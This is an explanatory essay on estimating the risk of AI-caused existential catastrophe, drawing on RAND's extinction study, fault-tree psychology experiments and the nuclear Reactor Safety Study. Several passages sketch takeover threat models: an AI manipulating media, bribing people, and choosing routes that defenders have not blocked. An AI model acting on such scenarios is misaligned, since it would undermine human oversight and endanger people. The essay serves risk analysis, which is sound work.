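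The Dutch example shows that a country may give up long before most of its people are dead, but the percentage killed is a poor measure of what conquest requires. The German army had already invaded and was threatening to bomb other cities. Britain lost more than 40,000 civilians in the Blitz, a several times larger share of its population, and kept fighting. The Dutch also had one government whose army could surrender for the whole country, whereas an AI would have to defeat or win over many governments. Germany lost control of the Netherlands five years later because Allied armies came from outside, but in a worldwide takeover nobody outside would be left to help.

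Even so, the argument exposes a gap in RAND's analysis. The team treats isolated communities as a major obstacle because an AI would have to reach them while the society maintaining the AI collapsed. If the AI already had lasting control, it could keep its maintainers alive and wouldn't need to hurry. Causing extinction would then be easier, but the AI would first have to take over, which may be the hardest part. It would also have to aim to kill people.

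The Observatory thinks that persuasion might make force largely unnecessary. An AI might use the media to manipulate what people believe, or steal money and pay people to do what it wants. The Observatory admits that this is speculative and that calculations can do little to prove or disprove it. It also finds the full report more worrying than Vermeer's article. According to the Observatory, the report treats two of the three routes to nuclear war, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks. The Observatory says the only reason the report doesn't conclude that they are existential is that a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

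Several commenters on the reply were not persuaded. One said it needed a concrete example. Another argued that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools for causing mass extinction, so critics who reject RAND's three should begin by naming a fourth. The same commenter accused the Observatory of changing the criteria, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction and had never suggested that a nuclear war with survivors would be acceptable.

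The last complaint is fair for the question RAND asked. An example of conquest doesn't refute a claim about extinction unless it comes with an account of how conquest would lead to extinction. The Observatory offers only a thin account, in which the AI takes control and later kills everyone by some unspecified means. But leaving takeover out of the study is a serious limitation for people who want to know about existential catastrophe as a whole.

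Asking critics for a fourth method is also reasonable, up to a point. Naming one is the most direct way to refute the hypothesis, and experts could then check it. But the critics' failure to name one wouldn't prove the hypothesis, for the same reason that three failures would not have proved it. Anyone who knew of a workable method would also have good reason not to publish it, so a lack of published examples is weaker evidence than it would be in most fields.

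Another commenter suggested asking sceptics roughly how many people an AI could kill at most. Anyone who gives a number above zero has to think about how the AI would do it, and can then try to improve the plan. This might be a good way to find out where a sceptic thinks the limit is. RAND would say the limit depends on the method, since nuclear weapons would not kill everyone but the most potent gases might.

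### Transitions and barriers

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) try to analyse the danger without a list of weapons. They ask what would have to happen between an initial failure and a permanent catastrophe, and which barriers would have to give way. In one illustrative sequence, an AI's action has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread, and people fail to stop them. This leads to a civilisation-scale catastrophe from which humanity fails to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, showing that a failure in one electricity network can spread to others does not prove that civilisation could never rebuild.

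The barriers include testing an AI before release, limiting what it can access, regulating its use, and intervening when something goes wrong. The sequence can begin without a misaligned AI, for example if a system does exactly what a malicious user asks, or if a company releases it too early because it fears its competitors.

RAND's findings fit this framework quite well, and show that different barriers matter for different threats. In the nuclear scenario, the last barrier holds because some people survive. In the pathogen scenario, it may hold if the pathogens don't reach isolated communities. In the climate scenario, it would fail, so people would have to rely on detecting and stopping the attempt. Calling all three "extinction scenarios" hides this difference, which matters a good deal when deciding what to protect.

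Sienicki and Sienicki also consider more outcomes than RAND does. They include extinction, the permanent loss of the capacity to sustain or rebuild civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never regain real influence over their future. Disempowerment might happen without any disaster, so listing weapons would not reveal this possibility. People could hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, until they no longer had the skills or institutions to take the decisions back.

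Sienicki and Sienicki's central thesis is that an existential catastrophe doesn't require an intention to harm humanity. This mostly doesn't conflict with RAND's first requirement, because RAND's claim concerns extinction by three particular methods, while Sienicki and Sienicki include gradual disempowerment, which plainly could happen without anyone intending it. When they discuss extinction, they largely agree with RAND that humanity is hard to wipe out because it is so dispersed, and that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why no group would survive. They don't describe a complete pathway by which everyone could die by accident.

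They decline to estimate the probability of any of these outcomes, but they do set out how the parts would fit together:

Total existential risk = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes if a catastrophe happens. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, Q is 95%, and the chance of losing control gradually is 1%. The first term is then 10% × 5% = 0.5%, and the total is 1.5%. An analyst who considered only sudden catastrophes would miss two-thirds of the risk.

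A good safeguard can also appear harmful to someone who looks only at Q, humanity's chance of recovering from a catastrophe. Suppose a safeguard halves the chance of a catastrophe to 5%, mainly by preventing the milder ones, and reduces the first term of the formula from 0.5% to 0.4%. The total risk falls, but Q also falls, from 95% to 92%, because the remaining catastrophes are worse on average.

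Studying barriers is useful partly because some of them work against methods nobody has thought of. If operators can reliably notice that an AI is doing something dangerous and shut it down, they may not need to know what it was planning. But Sienicki and Sienicki say that their routes are not exhaustive and that some pathways may bypass individual barriers, so they still face the problem of completeness. Their analysis is also much harder to prove wrong than RAND's. A biologist can dispute RAND's claim that a few thousand survivors could revive the species, but Sienicki and Sienicki leave every probability blank and most of the relationships in their framework unspecified, so they make few claims that an expert could test.

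They propose filling some of the blanks with narrower studies. Using existing systems, researchers could now measure how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time to respond, how often their intervention works, and how well essential services recover after a disruption. The results would apply only to the conditions the researchers tested, and a more capable AI might behave differently or be better at avoiding detection. A high rate of recovery from local failures also wouldn't show how well people would cope if the same thing happened everywhere at once, when no unaffected region could send help.

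## What lists leave out: evidence from psychology and nuclear engineering

RAND examined three ways of killing everyone, so readers of its report have to judge how much danger lies in the ways it left out. Psychologists have found that people make this kind of judgement badly, even about something as familiar as a car that won't start. Nuclear engineers have had to make such judgements about reactors, which have now run long enough to test one of the engineers' lists against what happened.

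### The car that won't start

The best-known experiments come from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). The psychologists asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and to estimate how many of the delays were due to each cause on a fault tree. They warned the students that the named causes "probably don't cover all possibilities" and gave them an extra branch for all other problems (the task's wording is in *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

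One group of 93 students saw the full tree, which had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26 students, each saw a tree with three of those branches missing. If the students in these groups had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' whole share to "all other problems". The psychologists also gave the task to professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

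| Who took part | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | What "other" should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only about 16% of the missing share to "other" in the first case and 28% in the second. They gave the rest to the branches they could still see. In the first case, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, although they had learned nothing new about batteries.

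Slovic and his coauthors described the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics accounted for about 41% of the missing share, well over twice as much as students who saw the same shortened tree. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still missed more than half of what had been left out, even though they dealt with the subject every working day.

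The figures in the last column come from people who saw the full tree, and nobody checked them against repair records. The experiment therefore shows that the groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. Leaving out pathways to an AI catastrophe could likewise make a catastrophe seem less likely overall, as well as making the listed pathways seem more important than they are.

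### Why people overlook the missing branches

Students may have kept the "other" branch small because they reasonably trusted whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they called credibility, against two others. The first, availability, is that people judge by what comes easily to mind, and the missing causes don't. The second, ambiguity, is that people may think of a missing cause but count it under a branch that is still there.

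To separate the effects of credibility, availability and ambiguity, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the fault tree was, and watched people come up with causes themselves and sort causes into categories. They traced none of the effect to credibility. Availability was a broad threat to people's estimates, and ambiguity made the estimates worse where the causes or categories were unclear.

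An analyst who writes her own list faces the same problem, because she will find it hard to allow enough probability for pathways she can't think of. If credibility were the explanation, she would have no reason to be fooled by her own list, and she could protect readers by telling them it was incomplete. But the students had already received that warning, and it didn't solve the problem.

Ambiguity probably affects lists of AI pathways too. Suppose an AI persuades an employee to hand over a password. One reader might count this as hacking and another as manipulation. If a list includes only hacking, the first reader will have allowed for this case and the second won't. The list therefore leaves out less than it seems to, though nobody can tell how much less.

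Everyone in the car experiments would have recognised a faulty ignition as soon as they saw it on the tree. The experiments therefore show that people give too little weight to causes they know about but aren't thinking of. They don't measure how many causes exist that no human would think of, such as methods only a superintelligence would find. People who argue from AI's general features care most about this second kind, so they need separate evidence for it.

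### How a list can exaggerate

A longer list isn't always better, because naming things can make them seem too likely. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch of the car tree into two, people thought the same faults were more important. Adding detail to the branches had only a small effect.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general account of this in 1994, called support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description gets a certain amount of "support", or strength of evidence, in a person's mind. If *s* stands for support, the judged probability of A as against its alternative B is:

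P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If someone splits A into two parts that don't overlap, A₁ and A₂, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). The parts together usually get more support than the whole, because each one reminds people of evidence they had overlooked.

As an invented example, suppose that "an AI causes a disaster by hacking" gets 2 units of support and "it doesn't" gets 8. The judged probability is 2/10, or 20%. Someone then replaces "hacking" with attacks on power grids, attacks on banks and all other attacks, and each gets 1 unit. The judged probability rises to 3/11, or about 27%, without any new evidence that AI systems can hack.

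Support theory also explains the car results. A cause has less support when it is included in "all other problems" than when it has its own branch. Pruning and splitting therefore produce errors in opposite directions for much the same reason. Without saying anything false, a pessimist can raise the apparent risk from AI by splitting a few pathways into many, and a sceptic can lower it by splitting up the obstacles.

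Vivid detail can also mislead people. A story can't be more likely than a broader claim that contains it, since the claim is true whenever the story happens. People who judge the story more likely commit the conjunction fallacy. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

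For the same reason, listeners who dismiss the claim that "a superintelligence would find some way to kill us" may take seriously a scenario in which an AI bribes a laboratory worker to release a virus, although the first claim includes the second. The journalists who wanted Coxon to say exactly how AI would kill everyone were asking for a specific scenario, which is useful because experts could check it, but audiences tend to find such scenarios more believable than they should.

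In the 1970s, according to Slovic and colleagues, leading researchers in genetic engineering drew public attention to the remote risk that newly created organisms might escape, and soon regretted it. They quote one account of the debate that followed: "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". Judging risks by what comes to mind can also make people complacent. Slovic and colleagues describe research on people who live on flood plains, who tended to treat the worst flood they had recently seen as the worst they needed to worry about. People may therefore underestimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened until somebody describes it well, and then overestimate it.

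An analyst therefore can't correct every list by adding to the total. Her estimate is probably too low for the pathways she knows about if she has a few broad entries and a small "other", but it may well be too high if she has forty narrow entries, each with a memorable story.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Psychology experiments use small groups and simple tasks, but nuclear engineers have spent years on a list. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) used fault trees and event trees to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* records that the idea persuaded an official named Hanauer, but he wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

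The team studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred. It estimated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, and put the uncertainty at a factor of five in either direction. After the study drew heavy criticism, the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method and wanted the regulator to use it more. But they found the study's error bounds "greatly understated" because of limited data, poor statistics and difficulty accounting for causes that disable several systems at once. They couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Robert MacNeil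 asked Lewis whether this meant the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were, and Lewis said that was "exactly right".

Reviewers on the industry's side agreed with the committee on most points, but they thought they could tell whether the study had overestimated or underestimated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12 and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Overly narrow bounds are also common in psychology experiments, where people who give a range they are 98% sure contains the right answer are wrong 20% to 50% of the time. Slovic and colleagues point out that the study set its bounds by the same procedure.

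### Whether the list was complete

Lewis and colleagues called it "conceptually impossible" for a fault tree to be complete in the mathematical sense. They proposed a more practical standard, that analysts be able to show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to risk. For the reactor study, they counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

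By that standard, the study had held up fairly well after three years. Nobody had found a new sequence of failures that doubled the estimate. US reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), long enough that early signs of an important unlisted accident might have begun to appear. Some members of the committee therefore thought the missing sequences would raise the risk by a small multiple at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence about the combined probability of so many known and unknown accidents.

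The committee's second reason for confidence was the reactors' operating record, which the list could not have supplied. Analysts of AI takeover have much less evidence of this kind. A reactor is much the same from one year to the next, so its past safety is evidence about its future safety, but we can learn little about what a far more capable AI system would do from years without a takeover by weak ones.

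The possible exception to the good record was a fire that someone accidentally started at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, seven months before the final study appeared. Because the builders had not kept the electrical cables far enough apart, the fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the core. At the worst point, the only source of extra water was a pump intended for another purpose. The staff improvised, repaired the valves they needed and shut the reactor down safely. Readers of the main study would not have learned that fire was an important way for an accident to begin.

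But the fire revealed an unlisted defence as well as an unlisted cause, because the study had also left out the staff's improvising. Lewis and his colleagues thought the study might have overestimated the risk, in large part because it didn't give people credit for coping with an accident. Kaveh similarly complains that AI extinction stories tend to leave out most of what stands in the AI's way.

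The study did include an appendix on Browns Ferry, and it shows how an exact figure can hide a misunderstanding. The last four pressure-relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because the operators had used them repeatedly until their shared supply of compressed air ran out. The analysts instead treated the time of failure as random and calculated a 63% probability that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and his colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

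Outsiders often find what an author has overlooked, but the study made this difficult. The NRC's summary of the review says that the report's lack of clarity crippled many attempts to check it, and that the study's staff ignored or evaded some good criticisms. Anyone who lists pathways to an AI catastrophe loses much of the benefit of outside review if other people can't follow how they arrived at the number for each entry.

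Lewis and his colleagues also suggested a way to rely less on a complete list. The events that can disable many systems at once are few and mostly known. Their list had eight entries, including fires, earthquakes, human error, acts of violence, and floods and tsunamis. Engineers who protect a plant well against these events don't have to trace every sequence of failures that might follow.

### What happened at Three Mile Island

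In March 1979, six months after the committee reported, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and reactor coolant began to escape. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators thought the valve had closed, and the leak continued for more than two hours. Engineers later found that about half of the core had melted.

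The accident mostly vindicated the list. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks, routine disturbances and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and his colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The President's Commission on the accident found that the regulator had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to small leaks like the one that occurred.

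The accident also exposed a weakness in how analysts represented people. Slovic and his coauthors blame poor training and control-room design for the operators' repeated misdiagnoses, which led them to take the wrong action. A fault tree can easily include an operator who forgets to open a valve, but it is much harder to include everything he might do if he misunderstands what is happening, because he may be acting exactly as he was trained to act in the situation he thinks he is in.

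The nuclear industry took up this kind of analysis after the accident, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). Engineers evidently thought an incomplete list was much better than none.

### Predicted and observed core damage

US commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2%. Even at the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, it was about 10%. A later analysis, *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, concluded that the accident was consistent with the study, but it assessed the probability of the small release of radioactivity, not of a core melt.

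The world's commercial reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The study's central estimate implies about one core melt in that time, but five reactors have had one: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That rate, about one per 4,000 reactor-years, is at the pessimistic end of the study's range and is harder to attribute to bad luck than a single early accident.

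Counting reactors makes the study look worse than it should, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. If we count accidents instead, there have been three, compared with the one that the study's estimate implies. If the true average is one, three or more accidents would happen about 8% of the time, so the record suggests, but does not prove, that the estimate was too low.

The comparison is also rather unfair, since the study was about American plants. Chernobyl had a Soviet design very different from either reactor the team examined, and Fukushima stood on a coast exposed to large tsunamis. Even Three Mile Island's reactor came from a different manufacturer. The United States has had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. The study's estimate gives about a 22% chance of at least one melt in that time, so the American record is not surprising. Engineers have changed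 their plants after each accident, so no single rate describes the whole period.

On this evidence, the study may have been too optimistic by a factor of a few, but not by a factor of a thousand. That is a respectable result for an incomplete list with poor statistics, and a good reason to try to list the ways a complicated machine can fail.

### Accidents and opponents

The study deliberately did not calculate the risk of sabotage. Lewis and colleagues approved, because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. The omission was sensible in a study of accidents, but it means the reactor record provides little evidence of how well such lists work against someone trying to cause a disaster.

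An overlooked fault can matter more when someone is looking for it than when failures are accidental. If engineers overlook a fault that causes one accident in a hundred, their estimate of accident risk is about 1% too low. If a plant can fail in ten equally common ways and they prevent nine, they cut the risk of an accident by 90%. But a saboteur who knows about the tenth can use it, and the work on the other nine may hardly slow him down.

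A saboteur may be able to disable all the backup systems himself, or wait until one is already out of service for repairs, so he doesn't have to rely on several failing together by luck.

Opponents have limits too. A saboteur has to find a gap that the defenders missed, and people may catch him looking for it. Even if he finds one, he may still be unable to do what he wants, because some defences work whether or not anyone foresaw his plan. The reactor study concluded that heavy shielding, thick pipes and automatic shutdown, which engineers had installed to deal with accidents, also made sabotage harder. Lewis and his colleagues added that a saboteur would find it much easier to cause an expensive shutdown than a core melt.

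Some AI catastrophes would be more like accidents. People could lose control gradually by delegating too much, without any opponent searching for weaknesses, and a careful list might catch most of the important causes. A misaligned AI trying to take over would be an opponent, and it might have read any lists that defenders had published. An analyst could still draw a fault tree for a takeover, but couldn't take the probabilities from past failures, as an engineer takes them from maintenance records, because the AI could choose its route after seeing which ones people had blocked.

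## Allowing for pathways nobody has listed

An analyst who knows her list of pathways is incomplete can add a residual category for the ones she hasn't named. Its probability is hard to estimate because she can't examine pathways she hasn't thought of.

### Numbers for "something unforeseen"

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed ways in which intelligent life from Earth might suddenly go extinct, in rough order of probability. He put "something unforeseen" seventh, below badly programmed superintelligence and above asteroid impacts, but did not give it a numerical probability. He thought it foolish to be confident that people had already imagined every significant risk, since future science might well reveal new ways to destroy the world. He left dangers he had considered and judged too unlikely, such as supernovae, off the list rather than counting them under this entry.

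The philosopher Toby Ord included a similar entry in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, estimating a 1 in 30 chance that some unforeseen risk of human origin would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. His total for all risks was 1 in 6, the figure in the title of AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), so unforeseen risks make up about a fifth of it. He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, less than a thirtieth of his estimate for unforeseen risks. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

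The best figures for AI come from an August 2020 survey answered by 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. They assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five named scenarios and "other scenarios". The named ones included a takeover by a single superintelligence, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse. On average, the researchers gave "other scenarios" 25%, more than any named scenario. The median was 20%.

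Some of that 25% reflects scenarios the researchers already had in mind rather than unknown unknowns. Most of the scenarios they described were unpublished, and at least a few were variations on the named ones. The figure is also not far above the 17% that each of the six options would get from an equal split. The car experiments raise the question of whether "other" would have shrunk if the survey had named ten scenarios, but nobody seems to have tested this. The researchers also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

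The best reason to give the residual category a substantial share is that earlier lists would have missed so much. Bostrom thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, except for an impact from space. A careful analyst in 1900 would have left out nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. Lists of AI scenarios have also changed quickly. At the time of the survey, almost all the scenarios researchers were discussing, apart from the single superintelligence, had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. This record is a good reason to reject a residual of zero, but an analyst can't use it to choose between 5% and 50%.

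History provides a firmer limit on the risk from natural disasters, including those with causes nobody has identified. Ord points out that humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural risks had given it a 1% chance of extinction per century, it would have had about a 2 in a billion chance of lasting this long. The real risk per century is therefore probably much lower. People are still inventing AI, so there is no such record for limiting estimates of its risk.

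A residual category can still affect what people do. If the total risk is 10% and a quarter of it comes from outside the named scenarios, blocking every named scenario would leave a risk of at least 2.5%, and more if a misaligned AI switched to other routes. People who accept figures like these have reason to put part of their effort into barriers that work against any method.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

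Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, approached the problem by asking how reliable a risk estimate is. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one in a million chance, she is really giving its probability on the assumption that her argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

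As an invented example, suppose the stated risk is one in a million, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is flawed. The first term is almost exactly one in a million. The second is 1% × 0.1%, or ten in a million. The total is therefore about eleven in a million, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

An estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and his coauthors cite an analysis of biomedical papers that estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals faced the same scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher.

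An argument can be flawed because its list of possibilities is incomplete. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because it left out the heat that radioactivity produces inside the planet. A more careful check might have caught the missing lithium reaction, but it could not have corrected Kelvin's estimate, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

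A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. In 1999, physicists estimated that a particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a kind of matter that could consume the Earth. Their argument had about thirty steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to estimate. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth hadn't. They corrected for this and got an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

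P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is wrong, is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and his colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider, the larger machine near Geneva. They suggest working backwards from the risk people are willing to accept. If the limit is an expected 1,000 deaths, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They think nobody should assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

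The same calculation counts against confident scepticism about AI. Suppose a sceptic goes through a list of takeover methods, finds that they all fail, and concludes that the risk is one in a million. If he is 95% sure that his reasoning is sound, and would put the risk at 2% if it weren't, his overall estimate should be about 0.1%, a thousand times his original figure. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000, he would have to be about 99.5% sure of his reasoning. Few people could justify that much confidence about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

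Confident pessimists have to make the same correction in the other direction. Suppose someone's argument implies a 99.99% chance of doom. If he allows a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and thinks the risk would then be 50%, his estimate falls to about 95%. Moderate estimates change much less. Carlsmith's original 5% would rise only to 6.5% if his argument had a 10% chance of being flawed and the risk would then be 20%. The formula is therefore most useful against people who are nearly certain, and most published estimates of AI risk are not close to 0% or 100%.

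One objection is that the formula could make anything look dangerous, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out. By the same reasoning, the sceptic in the example needs to use something like 2%, rather than one in a billion, only if he has some reason, independent of the formula, to think that a powerful AI might be dangerous.

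Someone assessing the risk can reduce the chance of a mistake by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. For example, a 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. It added that any that didn't would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that even if they could, the survival of very dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter. But arguments for being relaxed about AI may share a weakness. Someone might say that AI can't take over because it will lack certain skills, and also that people would catch it trying. Both arguments could fail together if AI becomes more capable than that person expected.

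### Learning from past surprises

Statisticians have a method for estimating how often something new will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised it during their codebreaking work in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a kind nobody has seen before is:

P(new kind) = number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases seen

Suppose an insurer has records of 100 factory accidents. Some causes appear many times, but 30 appear only once. The estimated chance that the next accident will have a cause that isn't in the records is then 30/100, or 30%.

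This works because 30 of the 100 accidents have a cause that appears in none of the other 99. An insurer who knew about all but one of the accidents, picked at random, would therefore have been surprised by the remaining one 30% of the time. The next accident should surprise her about as often if it comes from the same mixture of causes.

Such a figure would be useful for AI catastrophes, but no AI has ever caused an existential one, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Analysts could never collect a sample of extinctions, because nobody would survive the first to record it. They could count smaller incidents instead, but most of those involve weaker systems, and the causes that matter for a superintelligence may be very different.

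An opponent who chooses what to do also breaks the assumption that the next case will resemble the previous ones. Suppose the 100 cases are frauds against a bank, and the bank then makes every known kind of fraud impossible. The next successful fraud is certain to be of a new kind, but Good–Turing still gives that a 30% chance. The bank may also suffer far fewer frauds than before, which the formula can't predict because it estimates only the chance that the next case will be of a new kind, not how soon it will happen.

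Analysts might be able to apply the estimate to their own ideas. If many experts independently listed pathways, and 30 of their 100 suggestions came up only once, the next suggestion would have roughly a 30% chance of being new, a sign that the list was far from finished. But a low figure would show only that human experts had run out of ideas or had all drawn on the same sources.

### Classifying the ways to survive

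An author can make a list logically complete by dividing the possibilities with yes-or-no questions. *TASRA* (2023) does this for harms to society from AI, which it sorts into six types. The first covers technology for which no single institution is mainly responsible, and the others depend on what the creators intended and whether the technology served those intentions. Every harm should fit one of the types, so no "other" category is necessary. But an analyst can know this and still fail to foresee a particular harm.

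Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, classify the ways humanity could survive instead of the ways it could die. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The three philosophers describe two ways for each to fail:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
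- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The approach based on four ways of surviving deliberately leaves open whether AI would use weapons, a virus, economic power or something else. The risk is the probability that all four ways of surviving fail, so it includes attacks nobody has imagined. This should appeal to anyone who worries that lists of attacks are incomplete. But if the approach leaves out a way to survive, its estimate will be too high.

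Cappelen and his coauthors see serious problems with each story. The rapid progress of AI counts against technical plateau, and even without superintelligence, millions of human-level AIs running much of the economy and the military could be dangerous enough. A ban would need worldwide agreement among competitors who each gain by continuing. They think a serious accident might bring one about, but none of the accidents they cite has held back a technology for anything like a thousand years.

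Alignment requires only that an AI have no reason to destroy us, not that it be good. An AI with no such reason might still compete with people for resources or resist their attempts to control it. An AI that flew off into space wouldn't solve the problem either, because companies would go back to working on one they could use. Oversight also has to keep working for a very long time. If, for illustration, it had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, humanity would have about a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years.

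To calculate the risk, they estimate the chance that each story succeeds if the previous ones have failed. They then multiply the four chances of failure. The results for some imaginary people show how much the answer depends on the inputs:

| Chance of success | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
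| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

The strong optimist gives each story nine times the chance of success that the pessimist does, and their final estimates of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Soares's objection to multiplying stages also applies here, because someone who has no idea about any of the four stories and gives each a 50% chance ends up fairly optimistic.

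The stories may also fail together. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that, because of how the stories are related, a person with no reason to favour any outcome should put the risk higher than it first appears. For example, if AI is easy to improve, a ban is harder to enforce and an AI is harder to oversee. If the four stories have chances of success of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, instead of 50% each, the risk that all of them fail is 16.8% rather than 6.25%.

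### Whether the four stories cover everything

The division into two premises covers every possibility, because AI either becomes extremely powerful or doesn't, and if it does, it either destroys humanity or doesn't. But the four stories leave some possibilities out. For example, a nuclear war might end AI research before it succeeded, without any scientific barrier or ban. *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) describes a world of many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned, that deter one another from taking over. Humanity survives in that world even though AI progress never stopped, not all the AIs share its goals, and nobody oversees them.

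Cappelen and colleagues counted such a stalemate as a limiting case of oversight. Dung replies that it isn't enough for the scenario to fit logically within that category. If a person was thinking about human inspectors and off switches when she estimated the chance that oversight succeeds, her estimate didn't account for the stalemate. He thinks adding a fifth survival story called "everything else" wouldn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of a collection of scenarios without some idea of what is in it. The residual category for unlisted pathways has the same problem.

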